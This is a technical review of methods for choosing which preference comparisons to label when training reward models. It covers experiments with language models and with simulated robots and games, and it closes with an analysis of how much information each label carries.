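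An experiment from Google DeepMind suggests that selecting among a language model's own responses can make a substantial difference. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small Gemini model write 100 responses to each prompt and chose one of the 4,950 possible pairs to label. A larger Gemini model trained on human comparisons simulated the labellers. The researchers measured quality by how often this simulator preferred a response chosen by best-of-100 sampling to an ordinary one. The variance rule did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind a form of Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept choosing pairs that gave information about responses that were clearly not the best.

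Two suspected causes of Gleave and Irving's null result were also present here. The ensemble was ten small networks on one frozen base model, kept different only by a penalty for moving away from their different starting weights. The labels were also noisy. The simulator's two labels for the same comparison agreed only 62% of the time, about the rate at which two annotators agree on HH-RLHF. So neither a shared base model nor noisy labels rules out a gain from the variance rule. But a simulated labeller from the same model family may judge responses by features that the ensemble already has, so its members would miss fewer of the same features than they do with human labels.

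### What a better test would vary

The most important limitation of the tests on human labels may be the pool of available pairs. Gleave and Irving warn that new pairs of summaries, designed to be informative, might improve the reward model more than any pair in the existing dataset. Their rules also chose from only 16 pairs at a time, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues chose from thousands for each prompt. Testing generated pairs with real people would cost much more, because researchers would need new labels for every rule and every seed.

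The outcome also depends on how researchers estimate uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active choice with random choice under several estimation methods. Active choice clearly won with an ensemble and with two other methods that approximate a distribution over a network's weights. It failed with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions, and only matched random choice with the paper's own method. Gleave and Irving tried one kind of ensemble, and Oh and colleagues tried one selection rule, so neither result applies to active selection in general. Melo and colleagues' gain from adding prompt diversity shows that a different rule can succeed on the same human labels.

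The objection that the models were too small is weaker, at least for summaries. Melo and colleagues repeated their experiment with frozen base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and BALD still did no better than random choice. Nobody has run the equivalent test of online DPO. Oh and colleagues stopped at 7 billion parameters, and they expect that selection could add even less after stronger pretraining. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated labels, and matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. However, their method also kept updating the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to selection.

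Gleave and Irving propose a way to estimate how much any selection rule could gain on a given dataset. A researcher who already has all the labels could repeatedly add whichever comparison most improves accuracy on held-out pairs. This would give a rough upper limit, since a real rule has to choose comparisons without knowing their labels. If the procedure barely beat random choice on the Reddit summaries, better uncertainty estimates would not help there. If it beat random choice easily, the problem would be the selection rules.

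## Choosing comparisons by information gain or quality gap

The pair a reward model is most uncertain about isn't always the most useful one to label. If two responses are almost identical, the model will give each a close to 50% chance of being preferred, and the label will reveal little about any other pair. Statisticians have long had rules for choosing the experiments that best narrow down a model's weights, and researchers have now applied these rules to choosing comparisons. Other researchers choose pairs with a large gap in quality, which is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Several of these rules have beaten random choice, though mostly in tests with labels from AI models.

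### The information in one comparison

Suppose training adjusts only the weights w of a reward model's final linear layer. If h(A) and h(B) are the activations for two responses, let d = h(A) − h(B). The model's probability that a labeller prefers A is then p = σ(w · d), where σ is the logistic function. Let y be 1 if the labeller chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

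and its gradient with respect to w is (y − p) d. The more this gradient varies with the label, the better the label distinguishes between nearby values of w. Its covariance is the Fisher information. Since the variance of y is p(1 − p), the information in the comparison is

I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ × dⱼ. The information from separate comparisons adds up. With enough labels, the covariance of the errors in w is close to the inverse of the total.

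With a single weight, the matrix is a number. Suppose the weight is 0.46. If the activations of two responses differ by 1, the model gives the better one a 61% chance of being preferred, and the information is 0.61 × 0.39 × 1² = 0.24. If they differ by 3, the chance is 80%, and the information is 0.8 × 0.2 × 3² = 1.44. Uncertainty sampling would choose the first pair, which provides a sixth as much information. Even a prediction of 50% would raise that pair's information only to 0.25.

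Larger differences between two responses make a comparison more informative only up to a point, because the label eventually becomes predictable. For a model with one weight, a comparison is most informative when the model gives one label a probability of about 92%.

With many weights, the developer has to reduce the matrix to one number. D-optimal design maximises its determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose there are two weights and p is 0.5 for every pair. Two pairs that each differ by 1 only in the first feature give a determinant of 0, because their labels give no information about the second weight. One pair for each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. D-optimal design therefore favours varied pairs over the near-duplicates that Melo and colleagues found in batches chosen by BALD.

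### Testing D-optimal selection

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested this rule on reward models for language. They trained a small network on frozen embeddings of prompts and responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B. The rule used the Fisher information for the network's last layer, but they retrained the whole network after each batch of labels.

Checking every possible batch of 500 pairs from 20,000 candidates would take far too long, so the selection rule starts with all the candidates included, calculates how much the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly less, and keeps the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so two near-duplicates that differ from the rest of the pool could both be selected. A second version also accounts for pairs that already have labels.

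The researchers compared the two versions with six alternatives, including uncertainty sampling, a batch version of BALD, the largest predicted difference in score, and the determinant without the p(1 − p) term. The paper doesn't describe the sixth, which is presumably random choice. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, but existing reward models supplied the labels. The tests measured how well each trained model ranked 500 responses to a prompt, and how good its top choice was, according to the labelling model.

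Both versions of D-optimal selection did better than the alternatives and varied less between seeds. The paper plots quality against the number of labels but gives no figure for how many labels the rule saves. Smaller batches worked better because the model used for selection was updated more often. Selection takes little time compared with human labelling, because retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

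This method doesn't need an ensemble, so it avoids the problem of members that are too alike. It still depends on pretraining, because if the embeddings lack a feature people care about, the rule can't select pairs based on it. Shen, Sun and Ton suggest the rule works because the reward is already close to a linear function of good embeddings. If so, better pretraining should help this kind of selection.

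### Comparisons across prompts

Shen, Sun and Ton also let the rules choose pairs of responses to different prompts. In most cases this made every method more efficient, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. The Fisher information suggests why. Two responses to the same prompt that get nearly equal scores are often similar, so d is small, but responses to different prompts can get equal scores and still differ greatly. Uncertainty sampling ignores d, so it benefits when the uncertain pairs in the pool happen to have a larger d.

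It is less clear whether the gain would persist with human labellers. A reward model scores every response, so it can always rank a recipe against a proof, but a person may have no consistent preference between them. The model's ranking may not mean much either if its developers trained it only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, because the training loss did not determine how its scores compare across prompts. The paper acknowledges that rewards may not carry over from one prompt to another, but argues that they should when the prompts are closely related.

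### Pairs whose order is already clear

Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that standard designs reduce uncertainty even where it no longer matters. Two such designs are D-optimal design, which shrinks the overall uncertainty in the weights, and G-optimal design, which shrinks the largest uncertainty in any prediction. But a model that only has to order each pair correctly needs no more labels for a pair once the whole plausible range of the score difference is on one side of zero.

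Suppose the model estimates a lead of 1.5 for one response, give or take 1, and a lead of 0.2 in another pair, give or take 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but its range runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so the order is clear. The second runs from −0.2 to 0.6. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated lead|

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

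Their other algorithm comes with a guarantee. With a probability the developer chooses, it puts every pair in the pool in the right order. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on

ρ = min over allocations of labels, max over pairs, of (dᵀ I⁻¹ d) / (w · d)²

Here w holds the true weights and I is the information per label under a given allocation. The numerator is the variance of the estimated lead, and the denominator is the square of the true lead. A pool of clear-cut pairs therefore needs fewer labels than a pool with near-ties. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The researchers also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. The main term in their own bound matches it up to constant and logarithmic factors if the true leads are not too large.

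In an artificial example with 100 unrelated pairs, 99 have a true lead of 1 and the last has a true lead of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs about 10,000 labels and the simpler algorithm about 200, because the G-optimal method keeps labelling all the pairs until it has settled the last one.

But learning the order of that last pair has little value. With a reward gap of 0.1, people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a model that ranks the pair correctly will still fail to match almost half of their choices. Gleave and Irving blamed the failure of uncertainty sampling on labeling pairs like this. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is exactly linear in the activations and that the developer can repeatedly buy independent labels for the same pair. After choosing its pairs, the algorithm collects a second set of labels for them, because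 its error bounds don't hold for labels that influenced the selection.

The researchers tested a practical version of this algorithm only on synthetic data. It did better than five alternatives, but the tests used 10,048 and 20,000 labels for a pool of 100 pairs. That averages about 100 to 200 labels per pair, more than a developer would pay humans to provide.

They tested the simpler algorithm on human labels from HH-RLHF, using a linear layer on a frozen Gemma 2 2B and averaging over 50 runs. It predicted unseen labels more accurately than random choice and four other selection rules. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended close to the simpler algorithm. In a best-of-8 test scored by two other reward models, the simpler algorithm was also ahead on average at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection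 was relatively small, and some of the differences were within the margin of error.

This experiment is the best evidence here that selection can work with human labels. Like Gleave and Irving's experiment, it revealed labels from an existing dataset, but it used ten times as many runs, so it could detect smaller gains. The result applies only to a linear layer, so a developer who trains the whole network might not see the same benefit.

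### Selecting for a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* looks for pairs in which one response is much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each write a response. An ensemble of 20 small networks then estimates each response's score and a range of plausible scores. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, and an AI judge decides which is better.

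The paper proposes two rules:

- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and picks the response with the highest. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's.

Suppose the plausible scores are 1.5 to 2.5 for response A, −2 to 2 for B and −1.3 to −0.7 for C. DeltaUCB picks A and B because the largest plausible gap is 4.5 for A over B, compared with 3.8 for A over C and 3.3 for B over C. InfoMax, an existing rule based only on uncertainty, picks B and C, the pair whose preference probability has the widest plausible range.

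The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average gap between the preferred and rejected responses on the judge's scale of 1 to 5, followed by the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

| Selection rule | Quality gap | Reward model gain, RewardBench 2 | Policy gain, four benchmarks |
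|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.96 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson Sampling (two likely best responses) | 0.27 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 3.32 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.63 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Policies trained on pairs chosen by either new rule clearly outperformed those trained on randomly chosen pairs. Much of the gain is on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged benchmark, but on the other three benchmarks policies still gained an average of 8.3 points with DRTS, compared with 3.6 with random choice. The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough is also about policies, which performed better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs than on 60,000 random ones.

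The saving was much smaller for reward models. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. Even this may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings for each active rule using RewardBench 2, which also provides the final scores. When they repeated the process with five seeds, the average gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 27.8 for random choice. These runs may have used different settings, but they leave little firm evidence that active selection produces a better reward model. The policy gains held up better, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

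Always preferring the larger Qwen model (last row of the table) requires no judge or selection, yet it produced the best DPO policy and by far the worst reward model. DPO can improve a policy by moving it towards good responses and away from bad ones, but a reward model trained on the same data may learn only to tell the two Qwen models apart. This method did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

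### What the selector already knew

The selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* benefited from millions of curated comparisons that the count of labels saved doesn't include. Skywork-Reward-V2's developers had used them to train the 4-billion-parameter reward model that served as the ensemble's frozen network. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 83.9% on RewardBench 2, while the best reward model trained on the selected data reached 62.9%. A developer working on ordinary English prompts could therefore use the existing reward model. The method is meant to help with specialist subjects and languages that have little data, but existing reward models may be less reliable there, and the experiments don't test these cases.

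Choosing from a large pool also takes a lot of compute. Generating all 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and the selection loop took another 32. Judging all 30 took a further 600, but a developer would need to judge only the two selected responses, which would take about 40 GPU-hours if every response takes the same compute. On that assumption, active selection would take about 670 GPU-hours in total, while random choice would take about 80 because it needs only two responses per prompt. The extra compute may be worthwhile if experts supply the labels, but it is harder to justify when an AI judge does.

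### Choosing prompts by preference variance

A developer can also select prompts before deciding which responses to compare. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the policy write five responses to each prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the preference between every two of them. The preference variance is

PVar = average of (p − ½)² over all ordered pairs

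PVar is zero if the responses all score the same and approaches 0.25 when every preference is nearly certain. For two responses whose scores differ by 2, p is 0.88 or 0.12 depending on their order, so PVar is 0.145. The rule therefore favours prompts that uncertainty sampling would avoid.

The researchers prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its PVar, measured with the policy's own implicit reward. Prompts with very low PVar therefore can't change the policy much. The bound doesn't show that high-PVar prompts are useful, since they could produce large updates in a bad direction.

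In the experiments, the reward model chose the best and worst of the five responses for DPO. Policies trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance matched or beat those trained on a random half in all four combinations of model and dataset. Their lead in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The same reward model supplied both the variance and the labels, so selecting by variance may work partly by choosing prompts on which the model is confident.

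Selecting prompts by preference variance also worked better than selecting them by the gap between their highest- and lowest-scoring responses in all six tests, including those that used a reward model with only 1 billion parameters for selection. Preference variance averages over every pair of responses, so a single odd response affects it less.

In the paper's most prominent result, a policy trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance had a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for one trained on the full dataset. The labels came from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues call them human. The table with this result has no policy trained on a random 10% of prompts, so the improvement could come from training on less data rather than from the selection. Guo and colleagues did not train a reward model on the selected prompts in any of these experiments.

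### Uncertain steps in mathematical solutions

Active selection has a longer record of success with process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) estimated that it made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as uniform labelling. They mainly chose solutions that a small reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, so the method needs an answer key as well as the model's scores. To keep the experiment affordable, they used a larger reward model to supply the labels.

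In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) returned to selecting by uncertainty, without an answer key. Their method, ActPRM, adds an ensemble of final layers to one shared network. It selects a solution for labeling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the ensemble's average prediction is less than 95% confident or its predictions have a standard deviation above 0.005. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then labels the steps.

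Training on a full pool of 100,000 labeled solutions gave an F1 score of 67.3 on ProcessBench, and ActPRM matched it with half the labels. At that point, it scored 3.3% higher than random selection. Combining low confidence with ensemble disagreement worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the two thresholds on ProcessBench itself, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection.

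The researchers took their scores for random selection from partway through training on the full pool, which may understate what a completed run on half the data would achieve. A second experiment avoids this problem. ActPRM kept 563,030 of more than a million solutions as uncertain, and the researchers continued training the same model on either 256,000 of these or 256,000 drawn from the whole million-plus. Training on the uncertain solutions gave consistently better results.

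Selection takes little compute here because a 7-billion-parameter model only reads each solution, whereas the labeller is a much larger model that generates written reasoning. The paper also reports that ActPRM beat an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at 6% of the labelling cost. Selection cut the number of labels by only 47%, so it can't account for most of that saving. The earlier model's labelling method was also much more expensive.

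### Why these rules beat random choice

ActPRM shows that uncertainty rules can work, so the type of label probably explains part of their failure on preferences. A step in a proof is usually either right or wrong, and a strong model labels most steps consistently. Labeling a step that the reward model is uncertain about therefore probably gives it new information. Uncertainty about which of two summaries people prefer may instead come from disagreement among people. Most of the other experiments get their labels from reward models or AI judges, which also label more consistently than people do.

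The value of selecting for large quality gaps also depends on the pool of candidate responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chose from responses by models of very different ability, so a large predicted gap usually meant that one response was good and the other bad. Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps in online DPO, but their candidates all came from one policy, and selection often did worse than random choice. When candidates are similar in quality, a large predicted gap may reflect prediction error more than a real difference.

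Large quality gaps should also help policies more than reward models. A DPO policy benefits from a clear example of what to do and what to avoid, but a reward model eventually has to rank pairs of responses that are close in quality, which are rare in a dataset of obvious contrasts. This fits Pukdee and colleagues' simulation, in which clearer contrasts became a disadvantage once there were many pairs.

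## Reward learning in games and simulated robots

In experiments with video games and simulated robots, the reward network usually starts with random weights, while almost all the tests on language start from a pretrained network. Researchers can therefore use games and robots to study how selection works when a reward model has to learn everything from labels, which they can't do with a pretrained network. These games and robot tasks also have a true reward, such as a game's score or a robot's forward speed. Researchers can hide it from the policy during training and then use it to measure exactly how well the policy does.

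### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward network gives every time step a reward, and these add up to a score for the clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two clips, the predicted preference is

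P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(R(A) − R(B))

Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time limits the effect of a mistaken label on a Bradley-Terry reward model. If the model scores clip A 5 points above clip B and the labeller picks B, the assumption lowers the loss from 5.0 to 2.9. The loss on a single comparison can never exceed 3.0 under this assumption.

For the robot tasks, the reward network had only two layers of 64 units. With 700 human labels per task, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, some policies matched or beat those trained on the true reward, but others fell short, and the one for Qbert never passed the first level.

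The researchers also tried simulated labels, which always favour the clip with more true reward. On the robot tasks, a human label was usually worth between half a simulated label and a whole one. Human labels did better on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On Atari, human labels often performed about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Results with simulated labels are therefore somewhat optimistic about how well human labels would work.

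Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, while Gleave and Irving allow five minutes for comparing texts. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 and the computing for one Atari run about $25. Developers therefore had much less to gain from saving labels with games and simulated robots than with language models.

When people gave all the labels at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The policy had reached situations that none of the labelled clips covered.

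### Mixed results from the variance rule

Christiano and colleagues chose clips by drawing ten times as many pairs as they needed and keeping those on which an ensemble of three reward networks disagreed most. They called this rule a crude approximation. In tests with simulated labels, it did not consistently improve on random choice, and on some tasks it made the policy worse. They averaged only three to five runs per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

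Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis at Oxford, set out to explain these results. It tests seven possible reasons why active selection might fail:

1. The researchers keep training the old reward model instead of retraining it from scratch.
2. They collect too many labels at a time.
3. They use the wrong selection rule.
4. They use the wrong method of estimating uncertainty.
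5. The uncertainty estimates are poor.
6. The reward is too easy to learn.
7. Too few of the policy's clips are much more informative than the rest.

The second and fifth reasons came up again with language models, where large batches can fill with near-duplicates.

The experiments used two very simple environments, balancing a pole on a cart and moving around a grid. Clarke concludes that the benefit of active selection depends on two properties of the task, which correspond to the last two reasons. One is how many comparisons a good reward model needs. If random selection needs only a few dozen, a better selection rule can save very few comparisons.

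The other property is how often the policy produces informative behaviour. Suppose a developer can label 100 of 1,000 candidate pairs and has a selection rule that identifies every informative pair. If one pair in ten is informative, random choice finds about 10 informative pairs and the rule finds all 100. If every pair is equally informative, the rule does no better than random choice. If only one pair in a thousand is informative, the rule finds it, but the other 99 labels go to uninformative pairs. Selection therefore helps most between these extremes, and a developer may gain more from changing what the policy does than from choosing better among its existing clips.

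### Exploring before the first label

An untrained policy mostly twitches or falls over, which gives people little to compare. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless collected a quarter of their robot comparisons from such a policy. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead let the policy explore for 10,000 steps before anyone labels anything. During this stage, its reward for reaching a state s is

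exploration reward = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

where the neighbours are all the states visited so far, and a state records things such as the robot's joint positions and speeds. A familiar state has close neighbours and earns little, so the policy learns to move in varied ways.

This stage is self-supervised, but it trains only the policy, not the reward network. It reduces the need for labels by improving the pool of clips, so it affects the second of Clarke's properties.

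Whenever the reward network changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the reward for everything the policy has done so far, so that the policy can keep learning from old experience. With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks: Walker (two legs), Quadruped (four legs) and Cheetah (a running robot). An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward benchmark, even with more labels.

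Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on Quadruped with and without exploration, and exploration made learning faster and the final policy better. Both versions had 1,400 labels, so it isn't clear how many labels exploration saves by itself. Adding exploration to the 2017 method also helped on Quadruped and Walker.

In demonstrations with human labels, PEBBLE taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 method used 900 to teach Hopper to do a series of backflips. The two methods differ in several ways, though, and neither team measured how good the backflips were or how few labels would have been enough.

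### Selection on harder tasks and with unreliable teachers

Lee and colleagues also compared random choice with two uncertainty rules, ensemble variance and closeness to a 50% prediction. Both rules beat random choice on Quadruped, the most complex of the three locomotion tasks, but neither helped on Walker or Cheetah. With a simulated robot arm, the rules made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window, but generally helped on harder tasks. These results are consistent with selection helping only when a task needs many labels.

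These labels were always correct. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which depart from this ideal in different ways:

| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the correct labels |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
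| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Skip | Gives no label if neither clip shows the desired behaviour |

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did poorly with the teachers that gave wrong labels. Label smoothing, which helped slightly in Wang, Gan and colleagues' language experiments, did not protect effectively against these errors.

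The benchmark tested selection rules with PEBBLE on Quadruped. The two uncertainty rules did better than random choice. A coverage rule, which spreads the labels over clips that differ as much as possible, did no better than random choice and took longer. A hybrid rule, which first kept the uncertain pairs and then spread the labels over them, did worse than uncertainty alone.

By contrast, the gain on Melo and colleagues' summaries came from diversity. Near-duplicates may be less of a problem in B-Pref because each batch comes from a fresh random sample of clips.

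Ties may also help explain why uncertainty rules can work on robots and fail on text. With the teacher that declares ties, the uncertainty rules chose more tied pairs than the other rules did, yet still produced better policies. A tied pair gets a label of 50%, which correctly trains the reward network to rate the clips as equally good. A person who has to choose between two equally good summaries picks one more or less at random, so the label is 0% or 100%. A rule that selects many such pairs can therefore collect accurate labels from a teacher that declares ties, but mostly noise from people who have to choose.

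The comparison covers only one task, the locomotion task on which PEBBLE had already found that uncertainty helped. It therefore confirms that finding under more realistic labelling, but doesn't give a general ranking of the rules.

### Learning to predict the next state

Self-supervision can also train the reward network itself. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) train the network to learn how the environment responds to the policy's actions. They reason that people probably judge a clip by what happens in it, whereas an ordinary reward network scores each state and action without learning what they lead to.

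The network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers and uses it to predict a similar list for the next state. If ŷ is the prediction and y is the correct list, one version of the training loss is

loss = −log [exp(cos(ŷ, y)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(ŷ, yₖ)/τ)]

where cos measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the candidate next states in the batch. The loss is low when the prediction resembles the correct next state more than it resembles the others. A single linear layer then turns the list for the current state and action into a reward, and the comparisons train the network to predict preferences.

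Predicting the next state requires no labels, so the network can learn from every step the policy takes. Fifty comparisons of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, but a Walker policy takes 20,000 steps between batches of labels.

Metcalf and colleagues added this task to PEBBLE and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the true reward the policy earned, as a percentage of that earned by a policy trained on the true reward. Each cell gives the figure for PEBBLE alone, then the figure with next-state prediction. The percentages are averages over all of training, so they also reflect how fast the policy learned.

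| Task | 50 labels | 100 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 21%, then 62% | 34%, then 78% | 74%, then 90% |
| Quadruped | 38%, then 83% | 38%, then 67% | 56%, then 110% |
| Cheetah | 35%, then 70% | 40%, then 64% | 86%, then 94% |

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, claims that 50 labels now achieve what previously took 500, but this is true only for Quadruped. On Walker, the method needed 100 labels to match PEBBLE with 500, a fivefold saving. On Cheetah, even 100 labels were not enough, so the saving was less than fivefold. These estimates are rough because results varied a lot between runs. The 2024 results table also gives 31% instead of 83% for Quadruped with 50 labels, although the paper's abstract still reports 83%.

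The reduction in labels was smaller on the robot arm. On the button-pressing task, the method did as well with 2,500 labels as PEBBLE did with 5,000, but it had no advantage with 10,000. Successive states are very similar on these tasks, so predicting them teaches the network less. A simpler version of the loss, which only rewards similarity between the prediction and the correct next state, failed completely there because the network satisfied it by giving every state the same vector.

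The 2024 paper includes a control to test whether almost any extra training task would help a network that has seen only 50 comparisons. The researchers trained policies from camera images and replaced next-state prediction with a self-supervised task based on altered copies of the images. On Walker with 50 labels, this left the result almost unchanged, at 5.6% compared with 5.5%. With 1,000 labels, it raised the result more than fourfold. Next-state prediction helped at every number of labels, so what the network learned about movement seems to matter, not just the extra training.

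The paper also states that next-state prediction is especially useful when some labels are wrong, but its results are less clear. With 500 labels on Walker, the gain was 16 points with correct labels and 20 when the teacher reversed 10% of them. On Quadruped, where better features did not make up for the wrong labels, the gain fell from 54 points to 16.

A policy can also learn useful features just by learning to act. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that trained policies contain information about the preferences of people in their environment, and that a model can use this information to predict those preferences from less data. The method resembles linear probing of language models. The experiments did not use the predictions to train a policy.

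### Comparison with language reward models

Gleave and Irving conjecture that active selection fails on language because the ensemble members share a pretrained base model. In these experiments the members start from different random weights, and the variance rule sometimes helps. But it failed on Walker, Cheetah and some of the 2017 tasks, so selection can fail without a shared base model, though sharing one may make it harder. On Quadruped, the rule based on predictions near 50% also beat random choice, and that rule doesn't depend on disagreement between members.

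The next-state prediction results support the idea that unlabelled data can replace some labels by providing useful features. As with unlabelled text, the benefit seems to depend on how closely the extra training matches what people judge, since altered images did little for Walker when there were few labels.

The size of the savings does not carry over to language. A network without pretraining could learn the robot tasks from 700 comparisons because their true rewards are simple functions of positions, distances and speeds. Gao and colleagues' pretrained reward models, which were trained on simulated labels for text, needed about 2,000 comparisons before their loss was clearly better than chance. This is probably because text is much harder to judge, and it does not show that pretraining is harmful.

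A known true reward also makes the measurements cleaner than they would be with people, but it can miss what people want. PEBBLE reports that a Walker policy could earn the maximum true reward while walking on one leg. Teaching it to use both legs took 200 human comparisons, and the true reward could not measure that improvement.

Selection may also matter more in these experiments than in tests on a fixed dataset. A better reward network trains a better policy, which produces more useful clips for the next round of labels, so a small early advantage can grow. Online DPO has a similar loop, but Oh and colleagues' selection rule did not consistently help there.

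Metcalf and colleagues used the variance rule in all their experiments, so they don't show whether it still beats random choice once the network has learned to predict the next state. Repeating the simulated Quadruped experiment with both the variance rule and random choice, each with and without next-state prediction, would test more directly how pretraining and selection interact. Each member of their ensemble had its own next-state predictor, so a version in which all the members share one would be closer to a language ensemble built on a single base model.

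## Why human comparisons add little, and where they add more

Once a developer has a strong base model and a few hundred labels, more human comparisons raise measured accuracy slowly. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments on summaries, doubling the number of labels added about 1.1 percentage points. Wang, Lin and colleagues' largest reward model correctly predicted 64.8% of Chatbot Arena votes after training on 7,000 human-labelled comparisons, and 68.1% after training on a different set of 800,000.

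The claim that human comparisons add little doesn't apply to the first few hundred labels, without which the scores would be random. It is also a claim about accuracy, not about the quality of policies trained with the labels. Galatolo and Beloucif trained policies on labels from a linear probe and compared them with the model they started from. The policies won or tied about 77% of the time when the probe had learned from 250 human labels and 81% when it had learned from 500, and improved only slowly after that. But 2,500 human labels used directly for DPO produced better policies than the 500-label probe did, so labels that would hardly improve a probe can still improve a policy.

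The slow rise in accuracy has several possible explanations. Each label may carry little information. The base model may already contain most of what labels could teach. Disagreement between people may hide some of the improvement, or the tests may mostly measure judgements that nearly everyone shares.

### How many bits a label carries

A comparison has two possible verdicts, so its label carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Unreliable labels carry less. Suppose each label matches the majority's preference with probability p, independently of the others, and the reward model has no idea which response the majority prefers. In bits, the label then carries

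information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If two annotators agree 63% of the time and every pair of responses divides people in the same proportion, 75.5% of people prefer the more popular response and each label carries at most 0.197 bits. 100,000 labels then carry at most about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, which is roughly a page of plain text. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same agreement rate would give an average of 0.26 bits per label, so the total doesn't depend much on how the disagreement is spread.

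A label adds less information once the model can predict it. If the model is 80% sure which response the majority prefers, and its confidence is justified, the label adds 0.13 bits on average. At 95% it adds 0.04 bits, a fifth of what it added before the model could predict it. We therefore expect diminishing returns whenever new comparisons resemble the old ones, even if the labels are no noisier.

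But a few bits can matter greatly, because some affect accuracy much more than others. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly. Reversing the sign of all its scores lowers its accuracy to 30%, and one bit is enough to specify the correct sign. If each label agrees with the correct sign 70% of the time, about 30 labels identify it with 99% confidence. If a developer would otherwise have picked the wrong sign, those labels raise accuracy by 40 percentage points.

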